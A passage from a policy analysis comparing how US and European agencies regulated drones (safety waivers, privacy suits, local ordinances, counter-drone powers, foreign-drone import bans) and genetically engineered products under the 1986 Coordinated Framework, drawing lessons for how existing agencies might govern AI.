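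Applicants had trouble with the process too. The FAA produced a video and a list of guiding questions for them, but GAO noted that the agency had no guidance clearly explaining how its offices review a request. The June 2025 executive order directed the FAA to use AI tools to speed up the reviews.

The FAA wants all aircraft to share some information about their location electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035, but its roadmap gave no milestones for detect-and-avoid technology after 2026. The main recommendation in GAO's February 2026 report was that the FAA set out who would do this longer-term work, what it would cost and when it would be done. The Department of Transportation agreed.

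Accidents have been rare. The safety board investigated 37 drone incidents in the United States between 2006 and October 2024, and attributed five of them to mid-air collisions between a drone and a manned aircraft. The FAA expected the commercial fleet to pass one million drones by the end of 2025, and put the recreational fleet at 1.87 million.

Those figures are good, but they count investigations and leave out near misses. They also stop just before January 2025, when a hobbyist's drone made a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. The hobbyist had lost sight of the drone after flying it more than a mile into airspace closed because of the fire. The plane landed safely. He never applied for a waiver, so a waiver process would not have stopped him.

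Most of the flying during which the five collisions occurred was also done by drones that had to stay within their pilots' sight, so it is weak evidence of how often drones would hit other aircraft if thousands of them crossed a city every hour.

### Whether drones should have been legal by default

Some critics thought the FAA had the burden of proof backwards. Jerry Brito, Eli Dourado and Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the agency in 2013 that airspace, like the internet, was a platform whose best uses nobody could predict. Thierer called the general position "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may try new things unless someone can show that serious harm is likely.

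Companies provided examples of the delays caused by requiring approval before flight. In March 2015 Amazon's Paul Misener told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken so long to approve one of its test drones that the model had become obsolete. Amazon was already testing newer ones abroad. Zipline, a Californian company, began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016 but did not start regular medical deliveries in the United States until 2020. An operator that wanted a different aviation regulator had to leave the United States, which only companies with enough money could do.

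Defenders of the FAA can answer that Rwanda has far fewer private planes and helicopters flying low, so an approach that was safe there might not have been safe over Dallas. They can also point out that a mid-air collision can't be undone, and that the people at risk from one never agreed to the experiment.

The low number of collisions does not settle the matter, because caution may have prevented accidents or small drones may never have been very dangerous. Some evidence supports the second explanation, at least for flights within sight. In 2016 the FAA stopped requiring commercial drone pilots to hold a licence for manned aircraft and accepted a written test instead. The number of drones grew enormously, but collisions stayed rare. The licence requirement had probably added very little safety, as its critics had argued.

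The case for caution is much stronger for flights beyond the operator's sight, because the proposed safeguard depends on other aircraft broadcasting their positions, and many don't. Department of Transportation officials say that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to avoid collisions. But caution does not explain why the FAA took until 2025 to propose a rule on these flights, because in the meantime it was approving them one at a time, mostly on the basis of ADS-B.

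### Aircraft that use AI

Drones were a new kind of aircraft, so the FAA could draw on its existing expertise. AI inside an aircraft is a harder test of that expertise. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) asked whether the agency could regulate AI in aircraft with its existing powers in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

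They found that the FAA's legal powers were sufficient. No commercial aircraft may fly without the agency's certification, which covers every system on board, and the agency also licenses pilots and approves their training. The problem was its methods for checking software, which assume that the same input always gives the same result, that engineers can trace each part of a program back to a written requirement, and that they can test the typical range of inputs thoroughly. These assumptions are hard to meet with a system that has learned its behaviour from data, and the FAA had no standard for the quality of that data.

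The FAA also did not appear to employ the AI experts it would need to change these methods. It had dealt with earlier shortages by letting outside parties do some certification work, and watchdogs had warned for years that it supervised them poorly. Corrigan and colleagues were not aviation specialists and did not count the FAA's AI staff, so their finding on talent is an informed outside judgement.

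Even with these problems, the CSET study preferred existing agencies to a new AI agency, at least in the near term. A new body would take years to fund and staff. The study also concluded that it would be easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that uses it. Calo and Tutt had hoped to gather scarce AI engineers in one place, but the study suggests that knowledge of the industry may be even scarcer. The case for existing agencies is persuasive for an autopilot. The study conceded that it might not work for some chatbots, which may not clearly fall under any agency.

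The FAA has made some progress on method since then. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety has a section on preparing its workforce. Slides by the FAA (2024) distinguish "learned" AI, which stops changing after training, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in flight. A learned system meets the first of the old assumptions because it gives the same output for the same input, but it does not meet the second because nobody wrote a requirement for each of its parameters.

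An industry standard is supposed to address that. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on guidelines for aircraft systems built with machine learning. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. According to the abstract of *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research from 2021 to 2024, there is still uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently.

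The FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* describes adding engineers for aircraft certification and expertise in systems engineering, partly to oversee the outside organisations that certify on the agency's behalf. These additions address the CSET study's concern about outsourcing better than its concern about AI talent. The agency is also short of ordinary inspectors. In March 2026 the transport department's deputy inspector general told a House hearing that the shortage made it difficult to complete all the required safety inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026).

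The FAA has become a customer for AI. It runs air traffic control as well as regulating it, and Corrigan and colleagues mention critics who see a conflict of interest in an agency that helps develop ground systems and then certifies them. Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026) report in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* that three companies are working on an AI project to ease the load on air traffic controllers. One participant said the project was not focused on "safety critical functions", but if that changes, the agency will have to judge a product it asked for.

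The 2024 slides also state that the FAA "only has authority to regulate Safety", so it would have no power over an airline chatbot that misled passengers about refunds. For the same reason, the FAA left privacy out of Part 107.

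## Drone privacy, local limits and security in the United States and Europe

Campaigners had been asking the FAA for drone privacy rules since 2012, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, petitioned the agency to address surveillance as it brought drones into the national airspace. The petition came within weeks of that year's act on civilian drones, and more than 100 organisations and experts joined it, according to EPIC. They wanted the agency to consider how operators could use and keep the data they collected, how drones affected property rights, and whether someone could get a restraining order against a drone.

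### Too late, too early, and without standing

The FAA took 33 months to answer EPIC's petition, then dismissed it in a letter of November 2014 on the ground that privacy was "not an immediate safety concern". It promised, however, to consider EPIC's arguments while writing the rule on small drones. Three months later it published the proposed rule and said privacy was beyond the rule's scope.

EPIC sued in March 2015, 125 days after the letter. Requests for court review of an FAA order are normally due within 60 days. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. FAA* (2016), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the letter was unclear but held that EPIC should have filed within the deadline to be safe. EPIC had also challenged the proposed rule, but too early, because courts review only final decisions.

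When the FAA issued the final rule, Part 107, in June 2016, it gave a fuller explanation for not regulating privacy. It said it had never regulated cameras on aircraft except where they affected safe flight, and the drone provisions of the 2012 act did not mention privacy, so regulating it would be "a significant expansion" of the agency's authority. EPIC relied on another part of the act, which told the government to work out which drones would not "create a hazard" to the public. EPIC thought the FAA was reading "hazard" too narrowly.

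This time EPIC sued after 55 days, and it lost on standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the challenged rule causes and that a court could put right. EPIC offered statements from two members of its advisory board, one in Florida and one in the Boston area, who feared constant monitoring by delivery and reconnaissance drones. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. FAA* (2018), the D.C. Circuit said that Part 107 did not appear to authorise those flights, so it could not have caused the harm. The court found the remaining fear too speculative because it assumed that the rule would bring more drones to Boston or Tampa, that they would carry cameras, and that they would record these two people in a way that invaded their privacy. EPIC also claimed an injury to its own work but submitted no evidence of one, even though the court had reminded it to.

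So no court has decided whether the FAA was right about its mandate. EPIC was partly to blame, but the law on standing also made its case harder than a drone company's would have been. The judges noted that standing is ordinarily "substantially more difficult" to establish for people a rule does not regulate. John Taylor, the hobbyist who overturned the FAA's registration rule in 2017, did not have this problem because he had to obey the rule. Someone who thinks a rule protects too little has to show that a particular kind of flight will probably harm them. If an agency reads its mandate narrowly, hardly anyone may be able to get a court to review that reading.

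Instead of issuing a rule, the FAA and its parent department joined a process run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy. Dozens of people from industry, campaign groups and universities took part over 13 months, and in May 2016 they produced a set of best practices on privacy, transparency and accountability. The document is non-binding soft law, and some participants declined to support it, as the law firm Wiley recorded in *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process; Releases Consensus Document on Voluntary Best Practices*. A large company with a reputation to protect might follow it, but someone who uses a drone to spy on a neighbour probably won't.

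### What the city of Newton could forbid

Newton, a city next to Boston, tried to regulate some of what the FAA would not. Its councillors began discussing drones in 2015, mainly to protect residents' privacy, and in December 2016 they passed an ordinance with a $50 fine for anyone who broke it after a warning. Michael Singer, a resident with an FAA drone certificate and several drones, challenged four of its provisions. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge William Young of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts struck down all four.

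| Newton's rule | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Register every drone with the city clerk | Fell | The FAA had declared federal registration exclusive |
| Get the owner's permission to fly below 400 feet over private land | Fell | Together with the next rule, it amounted to a ban on drones in the city |
| Get the city's permission to fly over city property | Fell | Same reason, and the rule had no upper limit on altitude |
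| Keep the drone within the operator's sight | Fell | The FAA has its own rule, with alternatives and waivers |
| Do not interfere with manned aircraft | Stands | Singer did not challenge it |
| Do not conduct surveillance or invade places where people reasonably expect privacy | Stands | Singer did not challenge it |

Singer first argued that federal law left no room for local drone rules. This argument, called field preemption, succeeds when federal regulation is so extensive that a court infers Congress intended federal law alone to govern the subject. Judge Young rejected the argument because the FAA had written, when it issued Part 107, that state law might be a better remedy for some problems, including invasions of privacy.

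He relied instead on conflict preemption, under which a local rule falls if nobody can obey both it and the federal rule, or if it obstructs Congress's aims. The permission rules failed this test. Part 107 generally keeps drones below 400 feet, and Newton prohibited flights below 400 feet without the landowner's consent. A pilot would have needed permission from every landowner along the route, and from the city to cross a street. This in effect closed the airspace over Newton to drones, although Congress had told the FAA to integrate them into the airspace.

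Newton argued that it could register hobbyists' drones because *Taylor v. Huerta* had just stopped the FAA from doing so. That argument was better suited to a narrower ordinance, since Newton's covered every drone under 55 pounds, including the commercial ones that the FAA did register.

The reasoning on the line-of-sight rule fits less well with the rest of the ruling. Newton's version resembled the FAA's, except that the FAA also lets a second person watch the drone for the pilot and grants waivers. Judge Young relied here on earlier decisions that Congress had occupied the field of air safety, which is field preemption for one part of aviation. The ruling makes most sense if safety belongs entirely to the FAA, while cities can protect privacy without closing the airspace to drones.

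The ban on surveillance survived only because Singer did not challenge it. Without a register, Newton would have had trouble identifying the owner of a drone that broke the ban. Enforcement of federal Remote ID, which lets police trace a pilot by radio, was still more than six years away. The decision came from one trial judge and binds no other court, and he told the city that it could redraft the ordinance.

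### What the FAA leaves to the states

At least 44 states passed drone laws between 2013 and 2023, on subjects that included privacy, firefighting and the smuggling of contraband into prisons. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Updated Fact Sheet (2023) on State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft* gives government lawyers' view of which of these laws federal law allows. It claims that only the FAA may regulate aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace, at any altitude. It also says that the FAA's previous fact sheet, from 2015, meant the same thing.

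Outside that field, states can punish voyeurism or harassment by drone, require police to get a warrant for drone surveillance, and decide where drones take off and land. The lawyers thought that a citywide ban to protect privacy would very likely fail, as Newton's did, but that a limit on low flights over parks or schools would be more likely to survive.

The FAA also softened its position on registration. In 2015 it held that no state or city could add a registration requirement for drones in navigable airspace without its approval, and Judge Young deferred to that view in 2017. Its 2023 guidance accepts registration that is purely administrative and does not regulate safety. Under that guidance, Newton might have done better if it had asked only for a name and address.

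Commercial operators get extra protection from the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stops states from regulating the prices, routes or services of air carriers. The government's lawyers apply it to drone companies that have federal authority to carry goods between states. Under that reading, a town could enforce a rule against a hobbyist but not against a delivery company flying over the same street. A company has to meet stricter federal requirements to become an air carrier, but the protection from local rules gives it a reason to do so.

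*Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (Stanley, 2026), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objects to the whole arrangement. Stanley argues that an airliner flying from New York to Los Angeles cannot follow different rules in every county, but that a small drone is more like a bicycle. In his view, towns would regulate drones as they regulate leaf blowers if nobody had invented the aeroplane. He also points out that officials want local police to help enforce the federal drone rules, which nobody would suggest for airlines.

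This is a good argument about deliveries within one town. In College Station, Texas, residents fought an Amazon delivery service until the company closed it, but they had to rely on Amazon giving way. The argument is much weaker for a drone that inspects fifty miles of power line and crosses a dozen towns. Congress could treat the two kinds of flight differently, but the FAA probably couldn't do so alone, since its lawyers read the existing statutes as giving it exclusive authority over both.

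### Who may bring down a drone

The broad legal definition of an aircraft, which gave the FAA power over drones, also protected drones from the police. An officer who shot one down could break the federal law against destroying aircraft. Jamming its signal could violate communications laws, and taking over its controls could count as a computer crime. Even intercepting the signals between a drone and its pilot might be illegal wiretapping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

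In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from these laws so that they could protect particular sites from drones. The Defense and Energy departments also had limited powers. State prisons, where drones drop drugs and phones to inmates, had no such powers.

The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorisation act of December 2025, extended the powers to state, local and tribal police and prison officers, provided they are trained and certified. The Justice and Homeland Security departments issued the detailed rules on 1 July 2026. To save time, they put the rules into effect at once and took public comments afterwards.

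Officers need only an online course to detect and track drones, but to disable them they must also attend a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama. An officer must judge the threat credible before acting and keep the response proportionate. Police may use only equipment on an approved list that six federal bodies maintain jointly, and must tell the FAA within five minutes of switching on a system that can disable a drone.

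By July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies. In October a group of 29 governors asked for more training (Walsh 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). Congress closed the legal gap quickly once it acted, but training enough people to use the new powers will take much longer.

Jamming a drone also affects other users of the same radio frequencies, whom the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to protect. In July 2026 the FCC issued four decisions to help police use counter-drone equipment. One of them interpreted the statutory ban on jamming as not applying to the federal government, and possibly not to others working under federal oversight. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider all four. It thinks one ruling contradicts the FCC's own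 interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Agencies Establish Framework for State, Local Counter-Drone Operations* (2026).

The FAA's expertise still matters because a weapon that stops a drone can endanger an airliner. In November 2026 the departments of Transportation, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement on evaluating counter-drone equipment so that it doesn't interfere with aircraft. The work behind it includes a completed safety assessment of the military's high-energy laser, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) noted that the plan identified no single new or imminent threat.

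Stanley thinks governments are exaggerating the threat from ordinary pilots. Law enforcement and security people have told him that they can resolve virtually all illegal flights by finding the pilot and talking to them. This evidence is second-hand, but his sources would benefit from a more alarming answer. He also objects to a Trump administration order that treated flights over moving immigration-enforcement vehicles as violations of national defence airspace. Such an order can stop a journalist from using a drone to film an arrest. Airspace rules can therefore restrict who can film, even though the FAA regards cameras as outside its mandate.

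### A rule that was due in January 2017

In July 2016 Congress told the FAA to create a way for the owners of places such as refineries, chemical plants and amusement parks to request limits on drone flights nearby. The deadline was January 2017, according to *Citing National Security Needs, the FCC and FAA Take Steps on UAS* (Inman, LeBeau and Perry, 2026). The FAA published its first proposal on 6 May 2026 and later extended the public comment period. The rule is still a proposal.

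Under the FAA's *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), the owner of a permanent site in one of 16 sectors, such as energy, water or health care, would apply for a restriction. The owner would have to explain how a drone could harm the site and the possible consequences. The FAA would also ask whether the owner had already taken reasonable steps on the ground. It developed each sector's criteria with the federal agencies responsible for that sector, but its administrator would make the final decision. This seems a sensible way to use those agencies' expertise, since the FAA knows who uses the airspace but has little reason to know which part of a refinery is most vulnerable.

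The process could also be slow. Each request that passed a first assessment would have its own public comment period of at least 30 days, and the FAA based its cost estimate on more than 9,000 sites. The agency has already found it hard to judge waivers one at a time.

A standard restriction would stop hobbyists from entering, but most commercial drones could still cross the site by the shortest practicable route if they broadcast Remote ID and notified the owner. Stricter limits would apply around sensitive government sites. Neither type of restriction would let a power company jam or catch a drone. The main use of a restriction would be to keep law-abiding pilots away so that guards could concentrate on anyone who still flew there.

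Florida has its own law against knowingly flying a drone over many kinds of critical facilities, and prosecutors can charge violations as felonies. Parts of it might conflict with the 2023 federal fact sheet, which favoured security limits that apply only at low altitudes and let delivery drones pass above. But states had waited nearly ten years for the FAA to act, so it is understandable that one would go ahead.

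### The radio regulator and foreign drones

The most sweeping restriction on drones in the United States came from the FCC, which must authorise most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. It cannot authorise equipment on its "Covered List", which national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. New models could no longer enter the market, but those already authorised could stay on sale (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026).

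The FCC announced the first exemptions in early January 2026, and it now exempts some drones and components from countries other than China until January 2028. In February, the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, sued over the original ban. In June the FCC let in new Chinese toy drones after the Pentagon judged them low-risk, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*. In July, however, it tentatively decided to ban imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones, including models that fly in swarms, according to ChinaTechNews' *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026).

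Some sellers have apparently tried to get around the list by rebranding drones. *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions on Drones Indicate an Increased Focus* (Inman, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes proposed fines of roughly $200,000 in total against eight companies that failed to answer the FCC's questions. The FCC suspected some of them of selling listed drones under new names.

The FCC is involved because drones contain radios, and every new drone needs its approval before anyone can sell it. The agency made no finding of its own about espionage and has no special knowledge of flying, but an approval decision affects film crews, farmers and police departments all at once. That makes it the closest thing in drone policy to a rule on the model layer of AI.

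Such a rule is powerful, but it also affects many people who pose no danger. Stanley cites reports that DJI had about 80% of the US market, and he expects the ban to make drones much more expensive for ordinary people. Several police officials complained to him that losing foreign drones would cripple their programmes. The rapid exemptions suggest that the original category was too broad, a fault Wang and colleagues expect in rules that regulate a technology regardless of its uses. A model-layer rule for AI could also be too broad if officials defined its scope by who made the model.

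### Europe's two sets of rules

When the EU's drone rules, Regulation 2019/947, began to apply at the end of 2020, a general privacy law already covered cameras on drones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to nearly all organisations that handle personal data, including video in which someone is recognisable, and national data protection authorities enforce it. European aviation officials therefore did not have to decide whether privacy was their responsibility.

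The drone rules have some privacy provisions of their own. In the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights, operators must register themselves, rather than each drone, if their drone weighs 250 grams or more or could strike a person with more than 80 joules of energy. They must also register if a lighter drone carries a sensor able to capture personal data, such as a camera, unless the drone counts as a toy under EU toy-safety law.

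American hobbyists must register drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds, or about 250 grams, and a camera does not change that threshold. DJI has sold several camera drones that weigh 249 grams. A hobbyist can fly one in Ohio without registering, but in Austria the camera alone is enough to require registration. The weight limit is a reasonable measure of how badly a falling drone could hurt someone, but it does not reflect what the drone can record.

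European operators who want permission for riskier flights need procedures for complying with the GDPR, and most pilots of heavier drones take an online test that covers privacy. Member states may also restrict drones in particular zones to protect privacy as well as safety. Because that power belongs to the member state, a European city that wanted limits like Newton's might have to persuade its national government first.

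During the 2020 lockdown, Paris police used camera drones to check whether people were obeying the rules. After two campaign groups sued, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the police to stop in May. It found that the drones could identify people and that no legal text authorised this use of their data. In January 2021 the French data protection authority reprimanded the interior ministry for its use of drones, although it had no power to fine the state. In 2022 Parliament authorised police to use drones under certain conditions.

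The judges applied EU and French data protection law, which was written for all kinds of technology. The campaign groups also got a decision on the substance, which EPIC had twice failed to get. The comparison isn't quite fair to the American system, because the French groups challenged flights that were taking place, whereas EPIC challenged an agency for not writing a rule. But the United States has no general federal privacy law under which EPIC could have complained about the flights themselves.

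The European approach has weak points too. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and hobbyists may think this covers them. The Court of Justice of the European Union read the exception narrowly in *Ryneš* (2014), which concerned a home security camera that also filmed the public footpath. By the same reasoning, someone who films the street from a drone probably has to comply. A person who sees a drone over their garden still has to find out who is flying it, and data protection authorities also handle every other kind of complaint. General privacy law does not help much with hostile drones either, and the power to disable them depends mostly on national law.

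### How far the drone record applies to AI

The FAA resembles a horizontal regulator in that it regulates drones whether a film crew, a farmer or a delivery company flies them. But its mandate is mainly safety, so it covers one kind of harm, as a typical sector agency might. Supporters of either design can therefore cite its record.

The record on coverage and choice of regulator favours a single body. If a farmer's drone sprays a field beside a power line, the FAA is responsible for the risk to aircraft, so nobody has to choose between agriculture and energy officials. The farmer can't avoid the FAA by calling the drone farm equipment. If separate agencies regulate AI, the maker of a chatbot may be able to escape a health regulator by calling its product a wellness or educational tool.

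Supporters of sector agencies can reply that the FAA did this well because it already knew the airspace and had powers over anything that flew. They can add that having a single regulator did not prevent the privacy gap, which came from dividing responsibility by harm. A horizontal AI agency could have the same problem. If Congress created one to prevent catastrophic accidents, its lawyers might well conclude that copyright and loan refusals were beyond its scope, and people who disagreed would have the same difficulty establishing standing that EPIC had. Europe filled the privacy gap with a second general law that had its own enforcers.

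This part of the record should apply fairly well to AI, because it depended on how Congress wrote a statute and on who can sue. The safety record is harder to apply. A collision is a single, clearly defined harm, and investigators can establish when and where it happened. A general-purpose model's harms may be spread over thousands of conversations that no inspector sees, and nobody has found a measure of its danger that works as well as weight does for drones.

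General-purpose AI also has no such lead agency. Every drone flies through airspace that Congress had put under the FAA decades earlier, but no US regulator already controls something that every use of a model must pass through. The agencies for medicine, banking and aviation each have power over some uses. If each decides that a problem lies outside its mandate, as the FAA did about cameras, people who want a rule will have no obvious agency to petition, whereas EPIC knew to petition the FAA.

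## Genetically engineered products under three US agencies

Genetic engineering also had no lead agency when American companies began preparing to sell products made with it. In the spring of 1984 the White House set up a working group to decide whether existing laws were adequate. The group concluded that they mostly were, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) divided the field among agencies that already regulated food, farming and chemicals. The framework is the closest American precedent for governing one broad technology without a new law.

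The working group favored existing laws because they could protect the public sooner than new ones and would give companies more certainty. It also saw no workable single statute, because the products had so many uses, which different agencies already regulated. Wang and colleagues make much the same argument about general-purpose AI.

### Judging the product, with exceptions

The Framework treated the new techniques as an extension of older ones, such as selective breeding, that could produce similar or identical products. Under it, regulators were therefore to judge a product by what it is and does, regardless of how it was made. People usually shorten this to "product, not process". The FDA, for example, said it would treat an engineered food like any other food.

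A product's use generally determined which agency was responsible. If several agencies were responsible, one took the lead. The agencies promised reviews "of comparable rigor" and agreed to let each other's scientists take part in them.

| Agency | Main older laws | What brings a product in |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture Department | Plant-pest laws, now the Plant Protection Act | Genetic material from a plant pest |
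| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Pesticide and toxic-substances laws | A pesticide, even one that a plant makes for itself, or certain new microorganisms |
| FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Food, or a drug for people or animals |

The Agriculture Department did not really follow the principle. Its powers came from laws about organisms that damage plants, such as certain bacteria and viruses, and most engineered crops are not such organisms. But in the 1980s breeders usually moved new genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant tumours, and switched the genes on with DNA from plant viruses. A 1987 rule therefore covered engineered plants that contained material from a pest. In practice, the rule regulated the process, and it worked as long as nearly all breeders used the same tools.

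### Corn that only animals could eat

StarLink corn makes Cry9C, a protein that kills insects that feed on corn. The EPA regulated Cry9C as a pesticide, so before approving it for food the agency had to be reasonably certain that eating it would do no harm. The EPA was not certain of this, because Cry9C resisted heat and digestion, as many food allergens do. The developer had first asked for approval without limits, but in May 1998 the EPA approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use, and required the company to get farmers to sign agreements to respect that limit.

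Farmers planted 9,018 acres that year and 350,000 in 2000, which was less than half a percent of US corn, according to the EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2007). In September 2000 a laboratory working for a coalition of campaign groups found StarLink DNA in taco shells from a grocery store near Washington. Kraft recalled the shells nationwide within days, and other recalls followed.

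The failure had mundane causes. Taylor and Tick explain in *The StarLink Case* that the American grain trade routinely mixes corn from many farms. An executive at Aventis, which owned StarLink by then, said some growers had not known about the restriction or had forgotten it. The EPA was responsible for what farmers did with the crop and the FDA for keeping it out of food, but the FDA had no test for Cry9C. The EPA had not required the company to supply one because it had exempted the protein from the usual legal limits on residues.

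A survey that Aventis commissioned in December 1999 had also provided a warning. Two of the 230 StarLink growers surveyed had sold the corn for food or export, and another 12.6% did not know what had happened to it after they sold it.

The known harm to health, if any, was small. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA tested blood from 17 people who thought the corn had made them ill. The CDC's *Summary and Recommendations* reported no evidence that Cry9C was responsible but could not completely rule it out.

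The commercial damage was much larger. Some Japanese and Korean buyers avoided American corn, and the government offered to buy contaminated seed. Aventis gave up its registration in October 2000, and in March 2001 the EPA announced that it would no longer approve engineered crops only for animal feed. By 2007 mills and grain handlers had run more than four million tests. The EPA then proposed ending testing at mills because it estimated that even people with high exposure were consuming thousands of times less Cry9C than in 2000.

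The EPA's scientists were right to ask whether StarLink's Cry9C protein might be an allergen, and outside experts later agreed that it might. But the agency mistakenly relied on a limit on use that the grain trade could not carry out.

### A salmon that was legally a drug

The AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon with a growth-hormone gene from a Chinook salmon, and it reaches full size in about half the usual time. Congress had passed no law on engineered animals, so the FDA regulated the salmon under its authority over animal drugs. The statute's definition of a drug includes articles, other than food, intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body, and the FDA reasoned that the inserted DNA met this definition. The FDA's *AquAdvantage Salmon Approval Letter and Appendix* (2015) approves a piece of DNA at a particular place in a particular line of fish.

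Scientists created the founder fish in 1989. AquaBounty opened a file with the FDA in 1995 and submitted its first regulatory study in 2001. The FDA did not publish guidance on how it would regulate engineered animals until 2009, the year AquaBounty submitted its last study. The FDA approved the fish in November 2015, 20 years after AquaBounty opened the file. The company had spent more than $60 million by then, according to UC Davis' *Fishy Business* (2016), which strongly criticizes the delay.

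AquaBounty still could not sell the fish in the United States. Two months later the FDA banned imports until it had published labelling guidelines, as a spending law required. In December 2016 the agency nevertheless billed the company $113,000 for the year's animal-drug fee.

Fishing and environmental groups had meanwhile sued the FDA. In 2019 Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the salmon came under the agency's drug powers. But in *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2020), he found the agency's environmental review inadequate. The FDA had carefully shown that the engineered salmon were unlikely to escape, survive and breed in the wild, but it had not assessed what would happen to wild salmon if they did.

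The FDA agreed that it had to study the environmental effects, but argued that drug law then required it to ignore the results. On its reading, it could consider only effects on the treated animal, the people who handled the drug and the people who ate the animal. Chhabria replied that the FDA could surely refuse to approve a livestock drug whose factory would poison the local water supply. The FAA had read its mandate in a similarly narrow way when it declined to regulate drone privacy, but EPIC never got a court to rule on that reading.

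Chhabria left the approval in force while the FDA redid its analysis. The agency appealed, and by November 2022 a new assessment was under way (Saving Seafood, 2022). In December 2024, after failing to raise enough money to keep operating, AquaBounty announced that it would close its last farm and cull the remaining fish (AquaBounty, 2024). Environmental campaigners had also persuaded major grocers not to stock the salmon (FERN, *AquaBounty, developer of GMO salmon, to cease fish farming operations*), so faster approval might not have saved the company.

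### Designing a plant that nobody reviews

In September 2010 the lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro wrote to the Agriculture Department about a new Kentucky bluegrass that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had taken the genetic material from thale cress, rice and corn. It inserted the material with a "gene gun", which fires DNA into plant cells on tiny metal particles, instead of using *Agrobacterium*, a plant pest. The department's plant-health service, APHIS, agreed in July 2011 that the grass was outside its rules. APHIS's *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011) gives the whole argument in one paragraph: neither the grass nor any of the gene sources is a plant pest, and the method involved no pests.

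If Scotts had used *Agrobacterium* to put the same gene into the same grass, the Department of Agriculture would have regulated it, even though the grass would have behaved in much the same way.

APHIS could also have regulated the grass as a noxious weed, but it decided the grass was not harmful enough. The bluegrass was not a food and made no pesticide of its own, so neither the FDA nor the EPA had an obvious reason to review the plant, though the EPA does regulate the weedkiller. Brookings' *It's Time for a New Biotechnology Law* (2011) called the department's position legally sound. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that a plant with no potential to become a pest could now "escape regulation entirely".

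Scotts' chief executive, Jim Hagedorn, told analysts in December 2013 that the company had nearly shut its biotechnology programme after an earlier mishap, but had then created "a stunning array of products that are not regulated". The Cornucopia Institute's *By 'Editing' Plant Genes, Companies Avoid Regulation* (2015) includes his remarks.

The mushroom case had the same legal result but involved little of the strategy. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete a few letters of DNA from a white button mushroom, without adding any foreign DNA. The deletion disabled one of six genes for an enzyme that causes browning and cut the enzyme's activity by 30%. After an official encouraged him to present the mushroom, Yang asked the department whether it would be regulated, and in April 2016 the department said it would not.

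By then about 30 engineered organisms had bypassed the department's review in five years, according to Scientific American's *Gene-Edited CRISPR Mushroom Escapes U.S. Regulation*. Companies could still voluntarily consult the FDA about an engineered food. Developers who asked the department typically had an answer within three to six months. Approval of the salmon took 20 years, and the difference had more to do with which old statute applied than with the risk.

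### The 2020 rules and the return to the old ones

The Agriculture Department replaced its rules in May 2020, after more than 15 years of proposals. The new rules exempted plants whose genetic changes were of certain kinds that conventional breeding could also produce, such as replacing a single letter of DNA or adding a gene already found in the plant's breeding pool. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant qualified, and could also ask for written confirmation. Most other new kinds of engineered plant needed a review of their regulatory status, whatever method the developer had used.

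On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rules in a case brought by farm and public interest groups. The court found, among other faults, that the department had not addressed conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for changes that breeding could produce, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. The ruling left earlier decisions in place, and at least 99 plants kept their exemptions.

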